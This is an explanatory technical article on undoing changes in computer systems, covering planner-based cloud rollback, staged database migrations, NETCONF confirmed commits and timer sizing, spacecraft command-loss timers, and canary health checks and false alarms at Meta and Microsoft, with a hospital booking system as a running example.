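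The hospital could use the same method for its bookings. If it kept a log of requests such as "book this patient for 10:00 on Friday", it could restore Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, fix the fault and replay two days of requests. Some patients might then find that their slot had gone to someone else, and the hospital would have to contact them.

### Letting a planner find the reverse steps

Administrators who use a cloud service can't always tell which commands would restore an earlier state. They don't own the machines and can't simply copy a saved state back onto them. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* attributes the difficulty to customers' limited view of the provider's system and their indirect control over it, which they exercise only by sending commands.

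Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, found that undoing steps in reverse order, as a saga does, does not work on Amazon Web Services. One obstacle is automatic scaling, where a rule sets how many servers should be running. If a new rule has started extra servers, it will replace any that the administrator terminates, so the administrator has to deal with the rule first. Writing instructions for every such case by hand would be tedious.

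In their system, the administrator sets a checkpoint before starting, and the system records the state of the cloud resources at that point. If the administrator later requests a rollback, the system reads the current state and passes both states to a planner, which looks for a sequence of cloud commands that restores the earlier one. The planner also looks for backup plans to use if a command fails and the earlier state can still be reached. That would help with the failed compensations that leave a saga stuck.

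No sequence of commands can restore a deleted disk, so the system intercepts deletions. It marks the resource as deleted and carries out the real deletion only when the administrator commits the changes. In one example, an administrator terminates a server that has a fixed network address. To undo that command, the planner produces three commands that remove the deletion mark, start the server, and reattach the address.

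Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, added a check that can run before anyone acts. For each command and each relevant starting state, a planner looks for a way to return to that state after the command has run. If there is none, the system can warn the administrator and list the properties that prevent the undo. Checking a model with 35 commands required solving 1,330 planning problems, which took 11 seconds. The result stays valid until someone changes which properties have to be restorable. A narrower version checks a single command against the current state just before the command runs. This avoids false alarms about situations that never arise, but it requires querying the cloud each time.

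Executing the plan takes longer than finding it. Weber and colleagues needed plans of at most 20 steps in practical cases, and a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds to run. During an outage, the administrator would spend most of that time waiting for the cloud provider to carry out commands.

A rollback cannot restore some properties. A stopped server may get a new network address when it restarts, and a replacement for a deleted resource has a new identifier and creation date. The administrator therefore lists the properties that matter, and the check ignores the others. If the list is wrong, the check's result will be wrong too. For example, if the list omits a server's identifier but another program uses it to find the server, a rollback that creates an otherwise identical server will pass the check and still leave that program broken.

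Weber and colleagues describe a positive result as a formal guarantee that any sequence of the approved commands can be undone. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues, including Weber, point out that the earlier work shortened the list of starting states to keep the check manageable, which makes its conclusion uncertain. The model used in the 2013 test also left out unrecoverable failures and the data and programs inside servers and disks. A positive result is good reason to believe that the commands can be undone if they behave normally, but it is weaker evidence that they can be undone if they don't.

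Daum and colleagues also studied a less demanding goal. When an exact return is impossible, it may be enough to reach a state that is at least as good, meaning that everything true before is true again, even if other things are now true as well. The hospital could abandon its move at step 2 and leave the new database in place, unused, and the booking service would work as before. But the leftover database contains a second copy of patients' records, which is a privacy risk. The planner treats this copy as harmless unless someone specifies otherwise.

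In the 2012 design, the checkpoint and the delayed deletions are in place in advance, but the planner works out the reverse steps only when the administrator asks for a rollback. A pre-armed version would have to compute and store the plan before the change, then make sure it still applied before using it.

### How long the way back stays open

An autonomous system may not know when a reverse step will stop working. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services could supply this information. For each action a service offers other programs, its developers would write a matching undo routine. When a program requested the action, the reply would include an "undo context", which says how to start the undo and what limits apply. A limit might be a deadline, or a condition such as a cloud company agreeing to cancel an order but not to refund the payment.

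Often one service calls a second, which calls a third. Each service would combine the contexts it received with its own limits and pass the result back up the chain. The whole chain can be undone only until the earliest deadline for undoing any of its calls.

Suppose the hospital's switch to the new database involves three services. The settings service keeps old settings for 30 days, the network service keeps the old address until 9:00 tomorrow, and the login service keeps the old access keys until 17:00 today. The whole switch can therefore be reversed only until 17:00 today. If reversing it takes 40 minutes, someone has to start by 16:20. After 17:00 the hospital could still restore the settings and the address, but the software would have no keys for the old database.

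This part of *NaSh* is an untested suggestion for future interfaces. Its usefulness would depend on developers writing undo routines that work and keeping to the deadlines they state. Even so, it would give an autonomous system an expiry time for each individual action, which the classes and scores for AI agents' tools lack.

### Postponing the point of no return

Each of the hospital's first three steps has a simple reverse, provided that a condition still holds.

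| Step | Reverse | Condition for the reverse to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the new database | Delete it | No other program has come to depend on it |
| 2. Write to both and copy existing bookings | Stop writing to the new database | The old database is still receiving every booking |
| 3. Switch reads to the new database | Switch reads back | The old database is still receiving every booking |
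| 4. Stop writing to the old database and delete it | Resume writing, until the deletion | Someone first copies the missing bookings back |

Step 4 combines two changes, one harder to reverse than the other. Once the software stops writing to the old database, that database starts to go out of date. The hospital can still return to it by copying the missing bookings back, but this gets slower every day and may fail if the new database stores details that the old one has no place for. Deleting the old database can't be reversed, because the hospital then has at best an outdated backup.

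If the hospital did all four steps in one night, it would delete the old database before any patient had used the new one. If the new database then failed to handle a busy Monday morning, the hospital couldn't switch back.

Spreading the steps over several releases of the booking software lets engineers withdraw the latest release without touching the rest, because each release can run on the databases as the one before it left them. The first release writes to both databases. A few weeks later, once the regular comparisons show no differences, the second switches reads to the new database. The third stops writes to the old database, which engineers delete later still. By then, the new one has handled busy mornings, monthly reports and perhaps a server failure.

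The hospital can postpone the point of no return further by handling the deletion as Weber and colleagues do, blocking all access to the old database for a month before deleting it. If a forgotten program turns out to need the database, engineers can restore access in a minute.

Because of the delay, the hospital pays for two databases for several months, and engineers have to maintain software that writes to both. Someone also has to remove the old database at the end. If the team moves on to other work after the second release, the hospital may go on paying for the old database for years, and the engineers who know how to return to it may have left.

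### What a complete plan records

Before the hospital lets an autonomous system switch the reads, it needs a plan that another program or a tired engineer could carry out without having to work anything out. The plan for step 3 might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry for switching reads |
|---|---|
| Captured state | The database that each server reads from now, and the settings and keys for reaching it |
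| Authority | An account that can change those settings without further approval, and whose login does not depend on either database |
| Ordered steps | Stop any further switching, point every server back to the old database, then confirm that none still reads from the new one |
| Preconditions | The software is still writing to both databases, and the latest comparison found no differences |
| Deadline | 16:20 today, 40 minutes before the old access keys expire |
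| Trigger | More than 1% of booking lookups fail for five minutes |
| Check of success | One test booking made before the switch and another made after it both appear, and lookups work normally |

The check of success includes a booking made after the switch, so that it also catches a rollback that erases later work.

The system should check the preconditions and deadlines before it switches the reads, and again before it starts the rollback. If writes to the old database have failed in the meantime, switching the reads back would hide recent bookings from patients and staff. The plan must include an alternative for that case, such as stopping new bookings and calling an engineer.

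A plan can contain all of this and still fail, because the reverse steps seldom run and their faults go unnoticed. Brown and Patterson designed their email system to replay requests with the same code that handles them every day, so a bug in that code should show up long before an emergency. The hospital can similarly switch its reads back to the old database for ten minutes on a quiet evening. This tests the permissions and settings on the real servers, and if the test fails, the new database is still available.

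Engineers have to rehearse a more disruptive step, such as restoring a full snapshot, on a separate copy of the system. The copy will differ from the original in ways that matter. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model gap" for the difference between the conditions a test assumes and real conditions. In one example, a test replaces an outside service with a simple imitation that lacks the real service's limit on requests. Such a rehearsal might restore 200 bookings in a few seconds. If the real service accepts only ten requests a second, restoring two million would take more than two days.

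Rehearsals therefore need realistic amounts of data, and engineers should time them. The 40 minutes in the hospital's plan is a guess until someone has carried out the steps, and the 16:20 deadline depends on that guess. Assumptions also go out of date as software and equipment change, so a successful rehearsal in March is weak evidence about a rollback in October if the hospital has replaced its login service in between.

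## Automatic reversal when no confirmation arrives

The trigger in the hospital's plan starts a rollback when booking lookups fail, so a program has to detect the failures. A confirmation timer, like the one for display settings, instead rolls the change back unless someone cancels the rollback in time.

### The confirmed commit

Network engineers have a standard form of this safeguard, called the confirmed commit. It is part of NETCONF, a protocol that programs use to configure routers and other network devices. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), usually called RFC 6241, sets out the rules.

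A device that supports confirmed commits has a running configuration, which is in force, and a candidate configuration, a draft that has no effect on the network. The program making the change is the client. A careful change takes six steps:

1. The client locks the configuration so that nobody else can alter it.
2. The client edits the candidate, and the device checks the draft for errors.
3. The client sends a commit marked "confirmed". The device saves the old configuration, puts the new one into force and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the client sets another length.
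4. The client tests the result. It might check that it can still reach the device, or compare the device's routes with the earlier ones. Enns leaves the choice of test to the client.
5. If the test succeeds, the client sends an ordinary commit, known as the confirming commit, and the change becomes permanent. If none arrives before the timer expires, the device restores the old configuration.
6. The client releases the lock.

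The name "confirmed commit" is confusing because somebody still has to confirm the commit. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), a list of corrections to the standard, includes a clarification for readers who don't know the term from Junos, the operating system of Juniper's routers. It also notes that a successful confirming commit cannot be reverted. An engineer who then wants the old configuration back has to load it as a new change.

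Some devices boot from a separate startup configuration, so the client must also copy the new configuration to it. Otherwise, the change will be lost at the next restart, which may be months later.

### Lost connections and restarts

By default, the client must confirm over the same session, or connection, that it used to make the change. If the session ends before the client confirms, the device restores the old configuration without waiting for the timer. The device therefore also undoes correct changes that break the connection. For example, giving the device a new network address may end the session, and the device would then undo the change on every attempt.

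The client can attach a persist token, preferably a random string, so that the change survives the end of the session. Any session that presents the token can then confirm the change. The client can also send a cancel command to restore the old configuration immediately, for instance after a failed test.

| Event before confirmation | Without a persist token | With a persist token |
|---|---|---|
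| The session ends | The device restores the old configuration | The change stays and the timer keeps running |
| The device restarts | The device restores the old configuration | The device may continue with the change still pending |
| The timer expires | The device restores the old configuration | The device restores the old configuration |
| The client cancels | The device restores the old configuration, if the command comes over the same session | The device restores the old configuration, if the command includes the token |

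The entry for a restart with a token comes from a correction. One passage in the original standard required the device to restore the old configuration after any restart, but another allowed only an expired timer or a cancel command to end a commit with a token. When Jonathan Hansford pointed out the conflict on the standard's mailing list, Watsen (2019) replied that the second passage was right. The correction in the RFC Editor's list is weaker, since it permits a device to continue after a restart but doesn't require it to. A client that has lost contact with a restarting device should therefore check which configuration is in force before doing anything else.

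A message to the mailing list describes network elements that always restart when their configuration changes. Without a token, the restart rule would make such a device undo every confirmed commit, even if the change was good.

### What an expired timer restores

Andy Bierman, one of the standard's editors, raised a harder case on the mailing list in September 2013. A setting does not exist until a client sets it to 20 with a confirmed commit and a 60-second timer. Before the timer expires, the client changes the setting to 30 with another confirmed commit, which restarts the timer. No confirming commit follows.

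Suppose the client sends the two commits at 12:00:00 and 12:00:40. The timer then expires at 12:01:40. The device could go back to 20 or remove the setting, because the standard required the device to restore the state before "the confirmed commit" and there had been two.

Bierman's own software removed the setting. Two other editors, Juergen Schoenwaelder and Bjorklund (2013), agreed that later confirmed commits extend the first one. Wijnen (2013) asked whether the group could keep a note of the problem for any future revision. That December, Hansford submitted the correction that settles the question. Under it, the device returns to the state before the first confirmed commit in the sequence, so the setting disappears at 12:01:40.

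Returning to the original state is safer than restoring 20, because nobody confirmed 20 either. Restoring it would leave an unconfirmed change in force with no timer running. The disadvantage is that a good first change is lost along with a bad second one. A client can avoid this by confirming 20 before trying 30, but it then gives up the automatic return to the original state.

The RFC Editor has held this correction for a future revision of the standard, so a client should test how its devices behave. The case can't arise on Nokia's routers, because a later commit in the sequence may not add changes. Juniper's routers let a client postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit, according to Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. A faulty script that repeats the commit every five minutes could keep an unconfirmed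 change in force for as long as the script runs.

### How long the timer should be

Juniper accepts any timer from one second to 4,294,967,295 seconds, which is about 136 years. Choosing a useful length requires three other times:

- C is the time the client needs to check the change and deliver the confirmation.
- R is the time the reversal takes, including the time for the service to recover.
- D is the longest outage that users can tolerate.

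The timer, T, must be longer than C, or the device will undo good changes before the client can confirm them. In the worst case, the change breaks the service as soon as it takes effect. The outage then lasts until the timer has expired and the reversal has finished, so T + R must be less than D. Together, these conditions give

C < T < D − R.

A suitable timer exists only if C + R < D.

Suppose a router connects a clinic to its patient records, and the clinic can manage without them for 300 seconds. After a change, neighbouring routers need up to 60 seconds to adopt new routes, the test takes 45 seconds, and sending the confirmation, with retries, takes 15. C is therefore 120 seconds. If the reversal takes 40 seconds, the timer T must be between 120 and 260 seconds. Setting it to 180 seconds allows an extra minute for a slow check and limits the outage to 220 seconds. NETCONF's default of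 600 seconds would allow an outage of 640 seconds, more than twice what the clinic can tolerate.

C should be the time a slow check takes, rather than the average time. If one check in a hundred outlasts the timer, and an autonomous system makes 200 good changes a day, the timer will needlessly reverse about two of them. Each reversal disrupts the network, and a system that retries the change may switch the network back and forth between the old and new configurations.

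Restarting the timer lengthens the longest possible outage. If the client sends another confirmed commit after 150 seconds, the clinic could be without its records for 150 + 180 + 40 = 370 seconds. To keep the outage under 300 seconds, the client would have to send its last confirmed commit within the first 80 seconds.

Suppose the router also carries signals to a machine that can tolerate only 90 seconds without them. The check and the reversal take 160 seconds together, so no timer can both let the check finish and end an outage within 90 seconds. A 45-second timer would end the outage after 85 seconds, but it would also reverse every good change before the check had finished.

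The engineers then have to change one of the other times. The client could confirm after testing the connection for ten seconds and leave slower faults to a trigger based on health measurements. Or a second router could carry the machine's signals during the change, so that a bad configuration on the first does not interrupt them. If neither is possible, the timer can't make it safe for an autonomous system to change the first router.

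### Boot counters, watchdogs and spacecraft

Other machines also act when an expected signal fails to arrive, but they don't all return to an earlier state.

| Safeguard | What prevents it from acting | What the machine does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed commit | A confirming commit from a client | Restores the earlier configuration |
| Two-slot update with a boot counter | The new software marks itself as working | Starts the earlier version of the software |
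| Hardware watchdog | Regular signals from the running software | Restarts, and loads whatever is in storage |
| Spacecraft command-loss timer | A command from Earth | Resets to a known configuration |

Many phones, routers and industrial controllers can hold two versions of their system software in separate slots. An update goes into the unused slot while the old version keeps running. The boot loader, a small program that starts the device, then tries the new version up to a set number of times, say three. If the new version starts properly, it marks itself as working. If it hasn't done so after the last attempt, the boot loader goes back to the old version.

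A counter alone doesn't help if the new version freezes, because the device may never restart and use up its attempts. A hardware watchdog, a circuit with its own timer, resets the processor when the software stops signalling it. The boot loader can then count the failed attempt.

The number of times a device tries to start an update before reverting determines how long the outage lasts. If each failed attempt takes 90 seconds, including the watchdog's delay, and the old version takes 60 seconds to start, three attempts cause an outage of 330 seconds. Allowing only one attempt would shorten the outage to 150 seconds, but a power cut during that attempt could then make the device abandon a good update.

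The new software can also confirm too early that it works. If it does so as soon as it starts and then fails to connect to the network, it can no longer download a correction. It should contact its update server before confirming.

A watchdog's restart rolls back a change only if the old configuration is still in storage. On routers that have a separate startup configuration, engineers schedule a restart for ten minutes later, make the change without saving it, and cancel the restart if the router still works.

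NASA's two Sun-observing STEREO spacecraft each had a timer that reset the spacecraft after 72 hours without a command. According to SpaceRef, the reset was meant to correct any problem that might be keeping commands from getting through. Engineers could not change the 72-hour limit, according to *Saving NASA's STEREO-B* (2015), although the spacecraft were going to spend more than three months out of contact on the far side of the Sun. The timer would therefore reset even a healthy spacecraft about 30 times.

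In an advance test in September 2014, NASA sent STEREO-B no commands so that its command-loss timer would expire, having already run the test successfully on the spacecraft's twin (NASA, 2014). The timer fired on 1 October, and controllers lost contact immediately afterwards. NASA Watch's *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (2014) quotes NASA's first explanation, a series of problems in the guidance and control system. After the timer should have fired again, controllers sent commands without knowing whether the spacecraft could receive them, but NASA reported no response. They next picked up its signal in August 2016, according to ROOM's *NASA Makes Contact with STEREO-B Spacecraft* (2016).

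The timer had worked as designed, but a reset is itself a change and can expose a fault that would otherwise have done no harm. This is another reason not to set a timer shorter than the time a confirmation takes to arrive.

Distance can make the wait for confirmation very long. When Voyager 1's transmitter shut down, a command took almost 23 hours to reach it, according to NASA, so controllers needed about 46 hours to send a command and receive the result. A timer that allows for their confirmation must be longer still, so it can't prevent damage that becomes fatal within a day. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* also provides a stored sequence of commands, the Backup Mission Load, that would let a spacecraft carry on by itself if it never heard from Earth again. This sequence prepares the spacecraft to operate without contact rather than returning it to an earlier state.

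### How the safeguard fails

The device can detect that a confirmation has arrived, but not whether anyone checked the change. If a script sends a confirmed commit, waits five seconds and then confirms, it has tested only whether its own connection lasted five seconds. The device will reverse a change that cuts off the script immediately, but it will keep one that cuts off customers if the script can still connect.

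Even a client that tests a change before confirming it can miss a lockout if it tests over its existing connection, because many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. Suppose an autonomous system blocks all administrator logins by mistake. Its own session still works, so it confirms the change over that session, which stops the timer, and disconnects. No administrator can then log in. If the system had used a persist token and tried to confirm over a new connection, the connection would have failed and the timer would have undone the change.

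The same mistake can happen when administrators have a separate network for managing devices. A confirmation sent over that network will arrive even if every customer has lost service. The test therefore has to use the path the change affects, for example by loading a patient record from a computer inside the clinic.

A system that misunderstands the network may also choose a test that its mistaken change will pass. A separate program can reduce this risk by sending the confirmed commit on the system's behalf, withholding the confirmation token from the system, and confirming the change only after its own test passes.

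An expired timer restores the whole saved configuration, so it can also erase later changes, such as a rule that an engineer adds during the countdown to block an attacker. Enns warns of this and strongly recommends locking the configuration first. But the engineer could not then add the rule until the client released the lock.

A persist token makes locking less reliable because the lock ends with the session, but the unconfirmed change remains. The device will not let another client lock the running configuration during that time, but someone may still be able to edit it without a lock.

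Clients that share one candidate configuration can also mix up their edits before the timer starts, because a client that commits its own edit also commits any unfinished edits another client has left there. *NETCONF and RESTCONF Private Candidate Datastores* (Cumming and Wills, August 2026), a draft standard, would give each client its own candidate and reject a commit that conflicts with a newer change. If the timer expires while the client is still connected, the client gets its proposed edits back and can correct them. But the draft keeps the existing rules for confirmed commits, so an expired timer could still erase a change that someone else made in the meantime.

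A timer can also fail if it depends on the thing it is meant to protect. If a central controller runs the timer and has to send the reversal over the network, a change that breaks the network will block the reversal too. NETCONF avoids this by running the timer on the device. But a bad configuration could overload the device until the software that runs the timer stops. If a watchdog then restarted the device, it would restore the old configuration unless a persist token was in use, in which case it might start up again with the configuration that overloaded it.

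Sometimes a correct change removes the means of confirming it. Nokia warns against using a confirmed commit to switch its routers to the older "classic" configuration mode, because the router would change modes before the confirming commit could be sent.

When each device runs its own timer, some can also revert while others keep the change. Suppose a client changes the settings at both ends of a link, confirms the change at one end and then crashes. The other end loses its session and goes back to the old settings. Both devices have worked as designed, but their settings no longer match and the link fails. Enns recommends locking, changing and testing all the devices in parallel before making the change permanent on any of them, but considers a complete all-or-nothing guarantee too demanding to be practical. Sending the confirmations close together makes a crash between them less likely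 but doesn't rule it out.

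## Reversal triggered by health measurements

Unlike a confirmation timer, a health trigger such as the one in the hospital's plan undoes a change only when measurements of the service get worse. Engineers usually make the change first on a small part of the system, called the canary, and compare it with a control group of similar machines that still run the old version.

If the canary is as healthy as the control group, the deployment system extends the change to more machines and compares again. If the canary is clearly worse, the system reverts the change. If the result is unclear, the system can pause the rollout while it collects more data or refers the decision to an engineer.

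The control group accounts for changes in traffic during the day. An online shop may have more failed payments at six in the evening simply because it is busy. Failures will then rise in both the control group and the group that received the change, and the gap between them will stay about the same. Comparing failures only with the hour before would make the change appear to have caused the increase.

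### Meta's health checks

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change must pass on its way into Meta's live services. Many changes start in a test tier that imitates live traffic. They then go to a few machines or a small region, and then to larger and larger groups. At each stage, the deployment system waits a set period for problems to appear, then requests a verdict from the checker.

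A health check consists of a measurement, a threshold and a rule for when it applies during a rollout. Some thresholds are fixed, such as a limit of 90% on processor use. Others compare the changed machines with a control group, and KL and colleagues find these better at catching slow faults and faults that depend on traffic. A service's owner can switch off a check for the smallest canaries, which handle too few requests to support a conclusion.

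The checker collects the measurements and determines whether the check passed without human help. After a failed check, most of Meta's deployment systems roll the change back automatically, while some pause and alert the on-call engineer. Either way, the service's owner gets a message that names the failed check and the measurement behind it.

Every day, a separate program estimates how often each check has been right and flags the poor ones, but the owner has to fix them. Before using a revised check, the owner can run it on 30 days of past measurements to see which real faults it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised.

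Most owners never changed the default checks that Meta gives every new service. The defaults cover processor and memory use, crashes and errors, so a fault that shows up only in another measurement, such as the number of messages delivered, will pass unless someone has written a check for it.

### How much harm a canary allows

A simple formula estimates the damage a bad change does before the rollback finishes:

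failed requests = traffic × share exposed × added error rate × (detection time + reversal time)

The added error rate is the increase in the share of requests that fail. Suppose a shop's payment service handles 5,000 requests a second, and a new release makes an extra 20% of the requests it receives fail. Detection takes 60 seconds and reversal takes another 120. On a canary that gets 1% of the traffic, the release causes 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 180 = 1,800 extra failed requests.

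If the shop installs the release everywhere at once, the same delays cause 180,000 requests to fail. The real number would probably be higher, because restoring every machine takes longer than restoring a few. If the reversal takes ten minutes, 660,000 requests fail.

This advantage depends on the deployment system sending the change only where it should. Azure AD, Microsoft's login service, normally received changes in five rings over several days, starting with a ring that held no customer data. In an outage that The Stack describes, a hidden defect caused the deployment system to send a change to all the rings at once, so the staged rollout gave no protection.

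Introducing staged deployment can also cause an outage. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had one on 20 February 2026 while automating the manual removal of customers' address ranges from its service (Cloudflare, 2026). The work was part of a programme to put all changes through automated deployment with health checks. Cloudflare announced in May that the programme was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026).

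### How many requests a comparison needs

A release that breaks a fifth of all payments stands out within seconds. A rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes much longer to detect, because a difference that small can arise by chance.

Engineers have to decide how often they will tolerate a wrong answer. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the change is harmless and an 80% chance of an alarm when the fault is real. The number of requests needed in each group is then approximately

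n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the normal error rate and p₂ is the rate with the fault. The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, counting only rises in errors. The 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, so one in five faults that raise the rate to p₂ will still pass. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 18,500. The shop's canary handles 50 requests a second, so the comparison takes about six minutes. By then, the control group will have had about 18 failures and the canary about 37.

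| Error rate without and with the fault | Requests needed in each group | Time at 50 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 830 | 17 seconds |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 18,500 | 6 minutes |
| 0.1% and 0.11% | 1.3 million | 7 hours |
| 0.001% and 0.002% | 1.85 million | 10 hours |

A smaller canary doesn't always reduce the harm. With a tenth of the traffic, the shop's canary would need an hour instead of six minutes to collect 18,500 requests, and the fault would still cause about 18 extra failures in that time. The smaller canary does reduce failures during the reversal. It also helps with severe faults, where gathering and processing the measurements takes up most of the detection time.

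These numbers underestimate how much data engineers need, because the formula treats each request as independent. Real failures come in clusters. One broken server, or one customer whose software keeps retrying, can cause dozens of them.

The formula also assumes a single test at the end. If the system tests every minute and reverts the change at the first bad result, each test adds to the chance of a false alarm, and the overall risk exceeds 5%. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking as the data arrive. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses such a test to decide when to widen a release, and measures how many users or requests a bad release reaches before the test detects it.

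Running many checks has a similar effect. If a harmless change has to pass ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The shop can require stronger evidence before a check fails, but each check then needs more requests.

### Faults that appear too late

Some faults do no damage during the test, however much traffic the canary gets. A program with a memory leak uses a little more memory every hour and may run well for a day before it crashes. Other faults appear only during an unusual event, such as the monthly invoice run. A longer test would catch more of these faults, but KL and colleagues point out that a deployment system can't wait indefinitely, since other changes are queued behind the current one.

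Microsoft built an earlier system, Gandalf, partly to deal with this conflict between speed and coverage. It monitored changes to Azure, the company's cloud service. One part looked for obvious faults in the hour before and after each change and reached a decision in about five minutes, while another analysed up to 30 days of data and took about three hours (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Gandalf*, 2020).

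In one case, the operating system on some canary machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to a network program, too late for a six-minute comparison to detect. The update had installed new drivers, but its script did not install the matching firmware on one version of the hardware. Gandalf identified the update as the cause, although many other changes had reached the same machines in the meantime.

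When Gandalf rejected a change, it signaled the deployment system to stop the rollout and sent the responsible team a ticket with the evidence. It did not reverse the change on machines that already had it, so someone still had to prepare and run the rollback.

For changes to the machines that run customers' programs, Li and colleagues report a precision (the share of alarms that were right) of 92.4% and a recall (the share of bad changes that the system caught) of 100%. That recall means only that no bad change caused a high-impact outage, so less serious faults may have got through.

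For changes to the services that manage those machines, Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9% and its reported recall is 99.8%. The recall figure looks wrong. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 bad changes, a recall of about 95%. The published 99.8% matches the share of the roughly 1,200 deployments, nearly all of them harmless, in which Gandalf did not miss a fault.

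Gandalf's accuracy also depended on settings that engineers could use to specify how much each type of fault mattered. When Li and colleagues removed these settings for new types of fault, recall fell by 73%. A later Microsoft account describes wider use of Gandalf within Azure but gives no newer precision or recall figures.

### Changes that overlap in time

If errors rise after three changes reach the same machines within ten minutes, the measurements alone do not show which change caused the rise. Reverting the wrong change removes an improvement and leaves the fault in place. When Li and colleagues studied Azure's clusters, about 45% of them received more than one change a day.

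Gandalf counted each fault on a machine as a vote against the changes installed there before the fault and in favour of those installed after it. It also dismissed a suspected change unless that change accounted for at least 80% of the machines with the fault. Comparing machines greatly improved precision, because changes installed at the same time in one place are often installed at different times elsewhere.

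Such a system can still attribute a delayed fault to the wrong update. In another Azure case, a faulty update deleted a folder but caused no immediate trouble. When a customer later updated the operating system on a virtual machine, that update failed because it needed the folder. Gandalf attributed the failure to the operating system update instead of the update that had deleted the folder.

When a health measurement changes, the simplest rule is to blame the latest change to the system. *Praxium* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in cloud services, tests an alternative by installing five pieces of software in a row, one of which causes a fault, at intervals of ten, five or two minutes. At shorter intervals, several installations happen close to when the measurement changes, so the latest one is less likely to be the cause.

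The time each comparison takes limits how fast an autonomous system can safely work. If the system makes one change a minute to the shop's canary and each comparison takes six minutes, about six changes will be under test at any time. When one of them raises errors, the system can revert all six, including five good ones, or guess which one is at fault. To tell which change caused the errors, it has to finish each comparison before making the next change, which allows about ten changes an hour. Separate canaries would let it test changes at the same time, but two changes that each work alone may fail together.

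### The cost of false alarms

On 11 June 2026, an engineer rolled back a release after its reported response time rose by about 300%, although the service had not slowed down. According to *Backstitch* (2026), the release included a new version of a measuring library that counted its own long periodic calls as incoming requests and included their durations in the same statistic as those of real users' requests. A change can therefore alter the measurement without altering the service. Comparing the canary with a control group doesn't reveal this, because only the canary has the altered measurement.

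That rollback caused a delay. Rolling back a security fix does more harm because it reopens the hole. At Meta, false alarms also lengthened the queue of waiting changes and left more machines partly updated. Engineers stopped investigating checks that failed often, and some asked to delete them, so a noisy check can end up providing no protection.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a test has a low false-alarm rate, because most changes are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes are bad. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate will trigger rollbacks of eight bad changes and about 50 good ones, so about one rollback in seven will be justified.

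Meta reduced its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, mainly by measuring the quality of each check, improving the default checks and comparing better-chosen groups of machines. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failed checks and found that the reported rate was only 0.5% too low. KL and colleagues warn that a check loose enough never to fail catches nothing, but they give no recall figure, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the improvement came from checks that miss more faults.

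The right balance between false alarms and missed failures depends on the service. Li and colleagues found that teams with few engineers preferred to receive only true alarms, while teams running critical services wanted to catch every failure. When Azure had to fix the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in its processors, a change that would affect millions of customers, Microsoft tuned Gandalf to catch nearly everything and assigned enough engineers to investigate the false alarms. An autonomous system working at night has no engineers to do this, so it should probably pause on weak evidence and revert on strong evidence. Meta is extending its checks to report how badly and how widely a measurement failed, which would allow this kind of graded response.

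### Healthy measurements and harmed users

The payment software that charges some customers twice would pass every check on error rates, because each charge succeeds. Its added error rate in the exposure formula is therefore zero. To catch the fault, the shop would have to compare the number of charges per order in the two groups.

A fault can make a health measurement look better. If a release stops the checkout page from loading, customers send no payment requests, so none fail. Meta's health checks can include a rule for missing data, and KL and colleagues consider a check defective if it lacks one.

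Damage can also occur outside the part that changed. Suppose the canary sends badly written queries to a database that all the shop's servers share. The database slows down for all of them, so the canary looks no worse than the control group. Meta's checker therefore uses past measurements to work out which other services a change is likely to affect, and runs those services' checks too.

Engineers may dismiss evidence that an update is causing failures. Gandalf once stopped an update to Azure's compute service because failures had appeared in a different component. The team said the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update was at fault.

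AI services are especially hard to measure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In 14.5% of the serious ones, the model returned poor, harmful or wrongly blocked output while the service reported no error. Staff or customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate for AI services, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the monitoring may have improved since.

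### How often rollback ends an incident

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) examined 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Rollback ended 22.4% of them, more than any other method, according to a summary by Satarin (2023). Of the incidents caused by a configuration error, rollback ended 47% and correcting the configuration ended 21%. Repairing code or configuration by hand took considerably longer than rolling back.

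Other studies found rollback less dominant. It ended 15.2% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, compared with 22.4% for improvised fixes and 19.7% for spontaneous recovery. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) looked at a small set of incidents in detail and found that rollback helped resolve five, while deploying a correction helped resolve seven.

These shares are lower than one might expect, partly because many incidents involve no recent change. Restoring an earlier configuration won't fix a worn-out processor or an outside supplier's failure. Chen and colleagues attribute 27.2% of the serious AI incidents to infrastructure faults, such as hardware, network and storage problems, and 14.1% to how customers used the service.

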